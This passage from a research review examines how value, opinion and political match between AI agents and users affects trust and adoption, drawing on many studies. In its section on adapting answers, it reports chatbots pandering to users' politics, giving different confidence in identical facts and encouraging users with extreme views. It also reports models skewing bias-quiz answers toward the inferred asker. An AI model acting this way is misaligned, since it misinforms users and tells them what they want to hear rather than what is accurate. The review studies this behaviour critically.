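People whose personality was closer to their chatbot's were keener to adopt it (a correlation of 0.27). However, the medium chatbot was closest to most people, with a median match score of 0.72, against 0.30 for the low version and 0.54 for the high one. Once Rahman and Desai controlled for which version people had used, the match score explained only another 1.6% of the variation in intention to adopt, which could easily be chance, and another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was borderline. A larger sample might have found a clearer effect, but these results are weak evidence that people adopt agents that resemble them. A study of values could use two agents with opposite profiles, each equally far from the middle of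 the scale, so that neither matches most people by default.

### Match as the user sees it

*Measured match* is the similarity a researcher calculates between the user's value profile and the agent's. *Perceived match* is how similar the user thinks the agent's values are to their own. The two can differ because the user sees only what the agent writes and does, not its profile.

The difference caused problems for an early test of whether people trust agents that share their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and kept the 89 who passed an attention check, all between 22 and 32 years old. They used Schwartz's questionnaire to rank each participant's ten values, with the participant breaking any ties, and divided the ranked values into five pairs. Each participant then met five agents, each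 promoting one pair, from the two most important values to the two least important. Two participants with different values could therefore get quite different sets of agents.

The agents appeared one at a time, in random order, in a text chat about rescuing a hostage from a building in a marketplace. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. Each then added advice that reflected its two values. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper to the police, in keeping with national security laws, but let the participant choose the equipment. After each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

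Participants rated both the second and the third agent as more similar to themselves than the first, although the first should have seemed the most similar and the fifth the least. Among people who rated the second agent above the first, Mehrotra and colleagues found that their first agents had often promoted self-direction, universalism or achievement, while their second agents had often promoted stimulation, benevolence or security. Security is clearly much more relevant to an armed rescue than universalism is. The questionnaire is about life in general, so it can't show which values a person will care about in a particular situation. Participants may also have read values into the advice that its writers didn't intend. The three researchers who wrote it needed three rounds of revision to agree on the wording themselves.

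Marta's profile has the same limitation. It records that she values tradition, but not that tradition matters to her when she discusses hunting and hardly at all when the assistant compares insurers. An assistant whose profile matched hers exactly could still recommend a charity she hates.

Since the order of the agents had not worked as planned, Mehrotra and colleagues ignored it and analysed the ratings alone. Agents that people saw as more similar also got more trust. The correlation was 0.46 on Kendall's measure, which compares how two sets of ratings are ordered:

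τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation of 0.46 between perceived match and trust means that if you pick two ratings at random, ignoring ties, the one with the higher perceived match also has the higher trust about 73% of the time. Perceived match accounted for 31% of the variation in trust. It also correlated with belief in the agent's benevolence (0.47) and willingness to rely on the agent (0.37).

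Finally, participants picked one agent to take into the building. More than 72% chose the agent they had ranked highest for both similarity and trust, compared with the 20% expected from random choice among five agents. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values and 23% said the agent's advice was balanced.

### Why the correlation says little about cause

When the same person rates both trust and shared values within a few minutes, the two ratings can rise and fall together for several reasons, so the correlation doesn't establish that Marta would trust her assistant more if it shared her values. People who like an agent may rate it highly on everything, as with McKee and colleagues' ratings of real systems. Trust could also cause perceived match, because someone who already trusts an agent may assume that it shares their values. Good advice could raise both ratings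 too, since an agent that says something sensible about an armed kidnapper looks trustworthy and seems to think the way you do.

Differences between people can also create a correlation. If one participant gives all five agents a 5 for both similarity and trust, and another gives them all a 2 for both, the ten pooled pairs of ratings are perfectly correlated, even though neither participant sees any difference between the agents. Mehrotra and colleagues had 436 pairs of ratings from 89 people, and some of their correlation may come from participants who give higher scores in general. The choice of a partner is better evidence because it depends on how each person ranked the agents against one another, but the choice was imaginary and participants had just rated the agents when they made it.

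Random assignment would have solved most of these problems if participants had perceived the agents' values as intended. An experimenter who decides which agent promotes Marta's values can attribute a difference in her trust to that decision. Mehrotra and colleagues describe their hypothesis as partially accepted, but because participants did not perceive the agents' value match in the planned order, the results show only that perceived match and trust are correlated.

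### Showing users how well an agent matches them

Researchers can make sure people notice that an AI shares their values by telling them. Li and Xu (2025) did this in the second of two experiments in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, a preprint from Zhejiang Normal University in China. They asked whether the *value alignment effect*, their term for people's greater willingness to rely on an AI with similar values, is as strong as the preference for like-minded humans.

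In their first experiment, 145 young adults read statements about social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open to change, and said which was closer to their own views. Half were told the advisers were AI systems and half that they were people. Participants then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to consult each adviser, and chose whose advice they would adopt. They preferred the like-minded adviser by a wide margin. The average preference when seeking advice was 0.79 standard deviations above zero for both AI and human advisers. When adopting advice, it was 0.85 for AI and 0.92 for humans. Neither difference between AI and humans was significant.

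In the second experiment, 116 participants filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then saw charts comparing their profile with those of two advisers, one close to theirs and one far away. Li and Xu excluded anyone who misread which was closer, so the perceived match agreed with the measured one by design. They divided the dilemmas into questions of fact and questions of value. Participants again strongly preferred the like-minded adviser. On questions of value, this preference was weaker when the advisers were AI systems than when they were people. Li and Xu found no such difference on questions of fact.

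Li and Xu's explanation is that a question of value reminds people that an AI has no real values of its own, so they care less about whether its values match theirs. They warn that people may therefore be less alert to an AI's values in the decisions where values matter most. If they are right, Marta would be more put off when asking where to donate if a human accountant opposed hunting than if her AI assistant did.

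Li and Xu's participants preferred the like-minded adviser about as much for factual questions as for questions of value, although an adviser's views on tradition don't indicate whether it can interpret financial accounts. Song and Hu (2026), in *The dynamics of human trust in AI*, propose that trust in AI has two dimensions, instrumental trust and value trust, much as Everett and colleagues separate performance trust from moral trust. These kinds of trust may be distinct in theory, but Li and Xu's participants seem to have let an adviser's values influence whom they would believe about facts.

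The method probably explains part of the size of these preferences. Participants saw a chart of who was similar to them, then had to choose between two advisers they knew little else about. Many would have guessed what the experiment was about. The scenarios were imaginary, nobody used a real AI system, and the participants were all 28 or younger. In ordinary use, Marta would have months of correct payments to go on instead of a chart.

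A value match can also be defined as a shared approach to ethics, rather than similar scores on Schwartz's list of values. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), cited by Li and Xu, studied trust between people and robots when the two did or did not share such an approach. A utilitarian judges an action by its total consequences, so might sacrifice one patient to save five, while a deontologist holds that some actions are wrong whatever they achieve. Two people with identical scores on benevolence and security could disagree about that case, so comparing their value profiles would not reveal the difference.

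### Shared opinions and shared personality

Researchers can also use real conversations with an AI to test whether similarity matters, without any chart. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK argue with a chatbot for three to five minutes. The possible topics were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, animal research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Participants first answered questions about their opinion on the topic and how extroverted they were. Eder and colleagues then randomly assigned the chatbot, which was based on GPT-5, to argue for or against the proposal and to be extroverted or introverted.

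Participants gave higher ratings to chatbots that shared their opinion. They saw them as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with them. Eder and colleagues compared the effects of a closer match in opinion and a closer match in personality on a common scale, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of match:

| Rating | Shared opinion | Shared personality |
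|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

If anything, matching the chatbot's personality to the user's slightly lowered the ratings. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did and found it less warm, while both groups rated the extroverted chatbot equally well. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a chatbot that did little to help.

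This is much better evidence of cause than the hostage study, because participants stated their opinions beforehand and the chatbot's side was random. The chatbot had the same underlying model whichever side it argued, yet people thought it less competent when it disagreed with them. Marta's view of the charities could therefore affect her view of the bookkeeping, although the effects in the table are modest.

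The comparison between opinion and personality is less reliable. The chatbot's opinion was the subject of the whole conversation, while its extroversion showed only in how it wrote. When Eder and colleagues had another language model classify 50 simulated conversations, it identified the opinion every time and the personality 47 times, but they did not establish how clearly participants noticed the personality in a few minutes of chat. Extroversion is also only one trait, and a cold or careless chatbot might have lost more trust than one that opposed space exploration.

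An opinion is also narrower than a value. Two people who both care about fairness can disagree about quotas, and someone can oppose a tax because they value security or because they value self-direction. Eder and colleagues showed that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side in an argument, which is not quite the same as preferring one that shares their values. They deliberately avoided highly sensitive topics, so the results may not apply to arguments in which people feel their party or identity is at stake.

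Although people rated the disagreeing chatbot as less persuasive, it changed their opinions more. Part of this is probably a statistical artefact. Someone who scores as strongly opposed to a proposal on one questionnaire tends to score as a little less opposed on the next, whatever happens in between. That drift looks like persuasion if the chatbot argued for the proposal and like resistance if it argued against it. The experiment had no group that answered twice without talking to a chatbot, so the size of the drift is unknown. Some persuasion did take place, since people moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side on average, and drift in opposite directions should largely cancel out in that average.

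### When people follow an agent with different values

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured decisions instead of ratings. Participants faced dilemmas about which patient should get a kidney, and received recommendations from an AI with similar ethical values, from an AI with dissimilar ones, or from no AI. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on their decisions. But when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs.

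These findings are compatible because an AI can only change someone's decision when it disagrees with them:

changed decisions = number of disagreements × share of disagreements in which the person gives way

A similar AI rarely disagrees with a participant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it contradicts the participant on 10 of 100 dilemmas and the participant gives way on 4 of those 10, or 40%. A dissimilar AI contradicts the same participant on 50 of the dilemmas, and the participant gives way on 8 of those, or 16%. The dissimilar AI changes twice as many decisions, even though each of its objections is less likely to persuade the participant.

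The difference between the 40% and the 16% could mean that people put more trust in an AI whose values they share, but it could also arise because the two AIs disagree with them on different kinds of cases. An AI that weighs patients almost as the participant does will mainly disagree when the choice between two patients is close, and the participant may not mind switching in those cases. An AI with very different values will also disagree when the participant feels sure. In the table below, the participant switches to the AI's choice on 40% of close calls and 10% of clear cases, regardless of which AI is advising.

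| | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on close calls | 10 | 10 |
| Decisions changed on close calls | 4 | 4 |
| Disagreements on clear cases | 0 | 40 |
| Decisions changed on clear cases | 0 | 4 |
| **Total decisions changed** | **4** | **8** |
| **Share of disagreements in which the person gives way** | **40%** | **16%** |

The totals are the same as before, but this participant trusts both AIs equally. To rule out the difficulty of the choice as an explanation, an experimenter could have both AIs make the same unwelcome recommendation on the same dilemma, after each has shown its values on other dilemmas. If people still gave way more often to the similar AI, difficulty could not be the reason.

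Narayanan and colleagues report that the effect came from the similar values the AI displayed in its recommendations, not from people's perception of similarity. This is hard to reconcile with the hostage study, in which perceived match was associated with trust and measured match did not predict perceived match. Either people respond to an agent's values without being able to report noticing them, or something else about a similar AI's recommendations, such as how evenly balanced the decisions are, makes them easier to accept. In either case, a questionnaire about perceived similarity would not predict what people do with the advice.

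It isn't obvious whether a similar or a dissimilar AI is better for the user. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, set out the case for an adviser that complements human knowledge. People and algorithms both make mistakes, and an algorithm with different expertise might correct errors that a similar one would repeat. That argument works for Marta's tax return, which has a correct answer. It is harder to apply to decisions about kidneys, or to the casualty triage in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer. That study links similarity in how people and AI systems make decisions to both trust and delegation. Delegation adds a risk, because a user who hands over a decision may never see a recommendation they would have rejected.

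## Testing how political disagreement affects trust and use

Political disagreement is harder to study than other kinds because people link political opinions to parties. If Marta's assistant opposes hunting, she may object only to that opinion, or she may decide that the assistant belongs to a political camp she dislikes and start to doubt what it tells her about taxes. Eder and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side, but they deliberately avoided the most sensitive topics. Researchers who study party politics have to include them, and first need to establish which way an agent leans and whether users notice.

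### Quizzes and users' own judgments

The easiest way to measure a model's slant is to give it a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two of them. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions on social and economic issues, and a Pew Research quiz uses 16 questions to place people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in separate chats, repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot refused, and scored the most frequent answer.

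Mainstream chatbots mostly scored left of centre, but the two quizzes sometimes gave conflicting results. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, built by the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5% of them varied across the three attempts. Its scores don't show this variation because they count only the most frequent answer to each question. Google's Gemini refused to answer at all.

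Quiz results also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applied three major audit instruments to six leading models and reproduced the usual left lean in 30,990 responses. The answers shifted when the prompt suggested that the asker had different politics. The standard quiz prompt is therefore not neutral, and part of the lean it measures is sycophancy towards the kind of person likely to give a chatbot a political quiz.

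The format of a test matters too. In July 2026 the Washington Post tested whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial subjects. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. But the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side.

The alternative is to ask users about *perceived slant*, the political leaning they see in an agent's answers. This is closer to what affects their trust. Marta's assistant might answer on a quiz that governments should ban hunting, but if she only discussed her bills with it, she would never know. It might also refuse the quiz and still recommend the two charities. However, users can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so perceived slant is a poor measure of whether an agent's answers are accurate.

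### What Democrats and Republicans saw

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head, making 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The answers were anonymous, so participants' opinions of Elon Musk, for example, could not affect how they judged Grok.

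On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Their average ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Both Republicans and Democrats saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, although xAI advertises its lack of bias.

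Democrats mostly reported a left-wing slant, so partisans' judgments must partly reflect the answers themselves and not just a tendency to see bias against their own side. In one example, users saw an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning. The answer was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence.

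Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports results from a later round, in which Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models available by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. Brookings tested Grok at around the same time and found it had moved right on the Political Compass. The two teams may have used different versions, but that quiz alone would have given the wrong idea of how Grok's answers came across to users. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rankings should not be applied to current ones.

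An average can hide disagreement among users. Suppose 100 people score an answer as 1 if they think it leans left, −1 if they think it leans right and 0 if they see no slant. The average is 0 if all 100 see no slant, but also if 50 see a left slant and 50 see a right slant. The first answer would probably trouble nobody, while the second could make all 100 people distrust the developer. Researchers should therefore report the results for each party as well as the average, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do.

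### Asking the model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested the effect of a short instruction telling models to be neutral. Users found the resulting answers less slanted and better in quality, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would consider using the model. One neutral answer about the death penalty, from a Google model, included strong arguments on both sides and the point that states remain divided. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, and their interest in using the models in future rose modestly.

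This is fairly good evidence that people trust an agent more when it stops taking the other side. However, the instruction also made the neutral answers more likely to contain words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", and users may have trusted them more because they seemed more thorough. A researcher could check this by adding a third set of answers that argue for one side but are just as long and careful.

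Hall also compared answers that people judged to be slanted towards Republicans, slanted towards Democrats or unslanted. Members of each party rated the quality of answers slanted their way higher than members of the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than either kind of slanted answer. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want a sycophantic AI that repeats their politics back to them.

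That conclusion may be too generous. Some people probably call an answer unslanted because they agree with it, just as some PRISM respondents who asked for neutrality seemed to want an AI closer to their own opinions. Asking people to rate an answer's quality and slant won't reveal this. The neutrality instruction is more convincing evidence because it changed the answers themselves.

### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased

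Users may hear that an agent is biased before they see any sign of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of such warnings in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds.

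Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The second group read that AI systems can be biased in general and that companies try to correct this.
- The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones.
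- The fourth group read a similar warning with added details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, such as his donations to the opposing side, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians.

Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. It fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 in the group with the strongest warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by

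(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The warning without Altman reduced it by 23%, which suggests that his politics added little. The general warning made almost no difference. People therefore seem to discount an agent when they think it is biased against their side, and to shrug off the news that it might be biased in some unspecified way.

All participants talked to a disagreeing agent that had the same instructions, so the differences between groups must come from what they had read. Warned participants did not lose interest in the conversation, and those who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more than the control group. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and did not depend on whether the mistaken belief was typical of the participant's own party.

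The strongest warning also changed several attitudes towards AI. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Attitude after the conversation | Effect of the strongest warning |
|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT had been | −0.31 |
| Support for policymakers using AI to learn about policy | −0.24 |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions | −0.20 |
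| Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

The warning lowered trust slightly. If the ratings follow a normal curve and we pick one warned and one unwarned person at random, the unwarned person will have the higher trust rating about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. For willingness to use ChatGPT again, the figure is about 56%.

Both questions may also miss part of the effect. The trust question was about AI chatbots in general, so someone who had decided to switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot might not have lowered their rating. The question about future use covered only using ChatGPT to challenge one's opinions on economics and politics, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using it for other things.

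### Separating the party from the opinion

Marta may object to a political statement because of its content or because it sounds like something the other party would say. Researchers can't easily tell which from ordinary conversations, because people from the other party usually disagree with her and people from her own party usually agree.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated the effects of party and disagreement by varying them independently. In their experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, described their position, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. The researchers instructed it to stay civil in all four versions,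 so differences in manner should not explain the results.

Researchers can measure dislike of the opinion by comparing two chatbots from the same party, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. They can measure dislike of the group by comparing two chatbots with the same stance but different parties. The table shows how three ratings differed from those given by participants whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. Satisfaction and willingness are on 5-point scales.

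| Chatbot | Satisfaction with the discussion | Willingness to discuss politics with that party's members | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 | −0.495 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 | −0.447 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.255 |

Participants' satisfaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot agreed with them. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower when the chatbot disagreed, 0.28 points lower when it belonged to the other party, and 0.71 points lower when both were true. Disagreement therefore lowered satisfaction by 0.43 points when the chatbot belonged to the other party.

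Willingness to have further discussions depended mostly on party. Changing the chatbot's party lowered willingness by 0.63 points when the chatbot agreed with participants and by 0.59 when it disagreed. Disagreement lowered willingness by only about 0.2 points in either party. The question was about talking to the people the chatbot represented, so the answers don't show whether participants would use the chatbot again.

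Trust in AI followed neither pattern. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, one from their own party that disagreed lowered trust by 0.495, one from the other party that agreed lowered it by 0.447, and one from the other party that disagreed lowered it by only 0.255. Among chatbots from the other party, the one that disagreed left people with 0.192 more trust than the one that agreed. If dislike of the group and dislike of the opinion added up, a chatbot from the other party that disagreed would have lowered trust by 0.942.

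Kim and colleagues suggest that people lose trust in a chatbot when its opinion doesn't fit its party. A Republican chatbot that argues for a Democrat's position may seem like a bad imitation of a Republican, and participants did consider the mismatched chatbots less representative of their parties. If this explanation is right, some participants may have doubted the AI's competence rather than its intentions.

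The trust result needs replication because Kim and colleagues did not preregister it. Only 1,456 participants passed a check on how they perceived the chatbot, partly because some misread its stance. A chatbot's assigned politics can be hard to notice in other research too. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants rated how far chatbots were from their own politics, and ratings of chatbots designed to share their leaning overlapped heavily with ratings of those designed to oppose it (Cliff's delta = 0.29, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none).

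These chatbots also declared a party affiliation, which ordinary assistants don't do. Marta would have to infer her assistant's politics from its opinions, so she would have little reason to notice a mismatch. But if the assistant came from a hunting association and recommended the same two charities, she might well wonder whether it was working properly.

### Do people use a slanted agent less?

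In a nationally representative survey of 2,954 Americans from October 2025, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) found no sign that Republicans use chatbots less than Democrats. Republicans see more slant in chatbots, so we would expect them to use chatbots less if perceived slant drove people away.

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got political information from an AI chatbot in the past week | 22% | 20% | 19% |
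| Trust AI chatbots for political information most of the time or more | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Trust traditional media for political information most of the time or more | about 25% | not much different from Republicans | more than 50% |

Americans can divide by party over whom they trust, but they had not yet done so over chatbots. Age made more difference than party. Among adults under 30, 27% had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

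One possible reason is that most people had not thought much about the politics of chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that most of their control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's bias. People also use chatbots mainly for things other than politics. In Shin's survey, only a third of the 682 respondents who had got political information from a chatbot had used it to look for that information. And people may use sources they distrust. In the past week, 73% of Republicans had got political information from traditional media.

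The survey also can't show who uses which chatbot. If every Republican switched from ChatGPT to Grok and every Democrat did the reverse, the totals would stay the same. The survey doesn't cover later events such as QuitGPT, a campaign by left-wing organisers to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

Political agreement may affect how much power people give an agent. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 participants. People were more willing to accept and rely on generative AI when they saw its political bias as matching their own views. They were also more likely to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to support its use for approving loans and moderating social media. Messer explains that people take agreement as a sign of objectivity. If that is right, Marta might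 let an assistant that praises hunting read her messages, even though its views on hunting have nothing to do with how it handles private data.

As in the hostage study by Mehrotra and colleagues, though, the match is only what participants perceived, and they may have perceived it because they already liked the AI.

An agent can also influence people who oppose its politics. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that participants who talked to a biased model were more likely to adopt its opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even when it went against their own party. This is consistent with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that their strongest warning weakened ChatGPT's influence but left most of it intact.

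Much less is known about whether people keep using an agent whose politics they oppose. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants how likely they were to use ChatGPT again, but did not observe whether they did. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again at least four weeks later and found that most effects on political attitudes had disappeared, but they did not ask about trust in AI or use of it in this second survey. A stronger test would be to give regular users either a slanted or a neutral version of the same assistant for a month and record how often they return and which subjects they stop asking about.

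### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers have a commercial reason to care whether their models seem politically slanted. In the United States, they also have a political reason, because a Trump administration executive order on "woke AI" seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their own models. According to Hall, each company runs its own set of political prompts through its models and has an AI system score the answers. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias. Anthropic aims for *even-handedness* and has released its test for others to use. The report it published with Claude Opus 4.5 also covers how well the model presents opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. The refusal rate matters because a model that refused every political question would show no slant but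 would be useless to anyone who wanted to discuss politics.

Hall calls these tests serious and thoughtful but objects that the companies' own models do the grading. A model may not detect its own slant, and in his research with Westwood and Grimmer, AI ratings of slant often differed from those of Americans. The public may also distrust a company that grades its own work. Brookings adds that it is unclear whether anyone outside the companies has audited the tests, or whether the two companies measure the same thing. Surveys like the one by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall would avoid self-grading, but they are too expensive to repeat for each new model. Harrison reports that Hall suggests companies periodically survey small groups of users and train AI graders on their responses.

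Even a reliable test of neutrality would not be enough, because some questions have a right answer. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's meme tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall uses this case to argue that models should set out the competing views when a question turns on values, and say what the evidence shows when it is overwhelming. Users may see bias in the second kind of answer, but he thinks some facts and principles are worth that risk.

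### Adapting answers to the user's politics

A developer can also reduce perceived slant by giving different users different answers. Fisher (2025) lists "reflective neutrality", in which answers mirror the user's own politics, as one way to approximate neutrality, along with refusing to answer and presenting all reasonable views.

There is a decent case for adapting to users on questions of value. When Marta asks where to donate, she wants to support causes she believes in. An assistant that knows she hunts could suggest a group that restores wetlands, which would serve her better than recommending the same charities to everybody. Adaptation also keeps a company from imposing a single set of values on millions of people. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

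ChatGPT already adapts to users' politics to some extent. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by entering statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asking it eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied. Without such statements, ChatGPT's answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users.

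*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, used language models to play users with various political views. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, but never stated their ideology. In 60–90% of the conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Some chatbots even encouraged users to act on those views.

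The simulated users may have revealed their politics more clearly than real people do, which would exaggerate the effect. But the differences in confidence are hard to defend as respect for anyone's values. If the assistant told Marta that lead shot is harmless to birds and told her anti-hunting neighbour that it poisons them, both might be pleased with their answers, but at least one would be misinformed.

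Chatbots differ in how they respond to users' political views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a preregistered audit of 7,500 simulated conversations, covered subjects including abortion, Catalan independence and climate change. GPT consistently accommodated users' views, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users and engaged more with conservatives, but didn't accommodate them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The systems did accommodate users on a control question about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on politics were able to adapt but did not do so on contentious subjects.

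*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models from several families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones in political debates. This difference could lead a conservative who argued with such a model to conclude that it was biased against him, even if its first answer was balanced.

An agent that panders, giving each user answers close to their own opinion, can look neutral when it isn't. If two users with opposing politics each rate only the answers they receive, both may report no slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided this problem by having members of both parties rate the same answers. To detect pandering, an auditor could have simulated users with different politics ask the same question, then show all the answers to a politically mixed group of raters.

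Hall sees some merit in openly offering models with different political outlooks. Users would then know they had chosen a point of view, and no company would dictate values to everyone. But he asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

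## Letting users choose between agents that agree and agents that challenge them

People may say they don't want an AI that repeats their opinions back to them, yet still pick one when given the choice. Ratings are a poor way to detect this, because a participant can rate every agent highly. Choosing makes participants put one agent ahead of the others, whether they tend to give high scores or low ones. If they then have to work with the agent they picked, they have a reason to choose the one they prefer rather than the one they think the researcher favors.

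Researchers have asked people to keep an agent or go on without it, to pick one of several agents, or to say whether they would use an agent again. The last design measures only a stated intention, though people state it after some experience with the agent. These three designs can give different impressions of the same person. Suppose Marta has tried both Ledger, the budgeting assistant that clashes with her on tradition, and Penny, which doesn't.

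| Question | Marta's answer |
|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with Ledger, from 1 to 7? | 4 |
| Would you use Ledger again? | Probably |
| Ledger or Penny? | Penny |
| Ledger or your old spreadsheet? | Ledger |

Marta would keep Ledger if Penny disappeared, because she likes the spreadsheet even less. A researcher who asked only the third question might miss this and conclude that she had rejected Ledger. The fourth question is the closest to a test of whether she would abandon Ledger.

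### Keeping a game partner or playing alone

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) gave people this kind of choice in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. In their final experiment, 301 participants in the United States played a one-minute game called Coins with an AI agent. The two players move around a small room and pick up coins, each in one player's colour. A player gets 3 points for any coin they take, and the other player gets 2 points only if the coin is in the taker's own colour. A considerate player therefore leaves the other's coins alone, while a selfish one takes everything. Participants earned a bonus based on their points.

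McKee and colleagues trained four agents, two to value the participant's points as much as their own and two to value only their own. One agent of each kind was clumsy, because half the time a random move replaced the one it had selected. Each participant played with one randomly assigned agent and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it was. They then learned there would be one more round, chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone, and played it that way.

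The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted the decision. The measure of fit is 0 if the information is no help and 1 if the prediction is perfect.

| Information used | Fit |
|---|---|
| The participant's score in the first round | 0.101 |
| Which of the four agents they had played with | 0.188 |
| How warm and competent they found the agent | 0.242 |

People's impressions of the agent predicted their choice better than how well they had done with it, though a good deal remained unexplained. Nearly all of the predictive power came from warmth. Each extra point of warmth on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of keeping the agent by 2.10. Someone with an even chance of keeping it would, after one more point, have a chance of

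2.10 / (1 + 2.10) ≈ 68%

Perceived competence made no detectable difference. When McKee and colleagues put all three measures into one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds by 2.27, and the same increase in score by 1.47. The paper's main text also lists competence as a significant predictor, but the appendix shows that it was not (p = 0.44).

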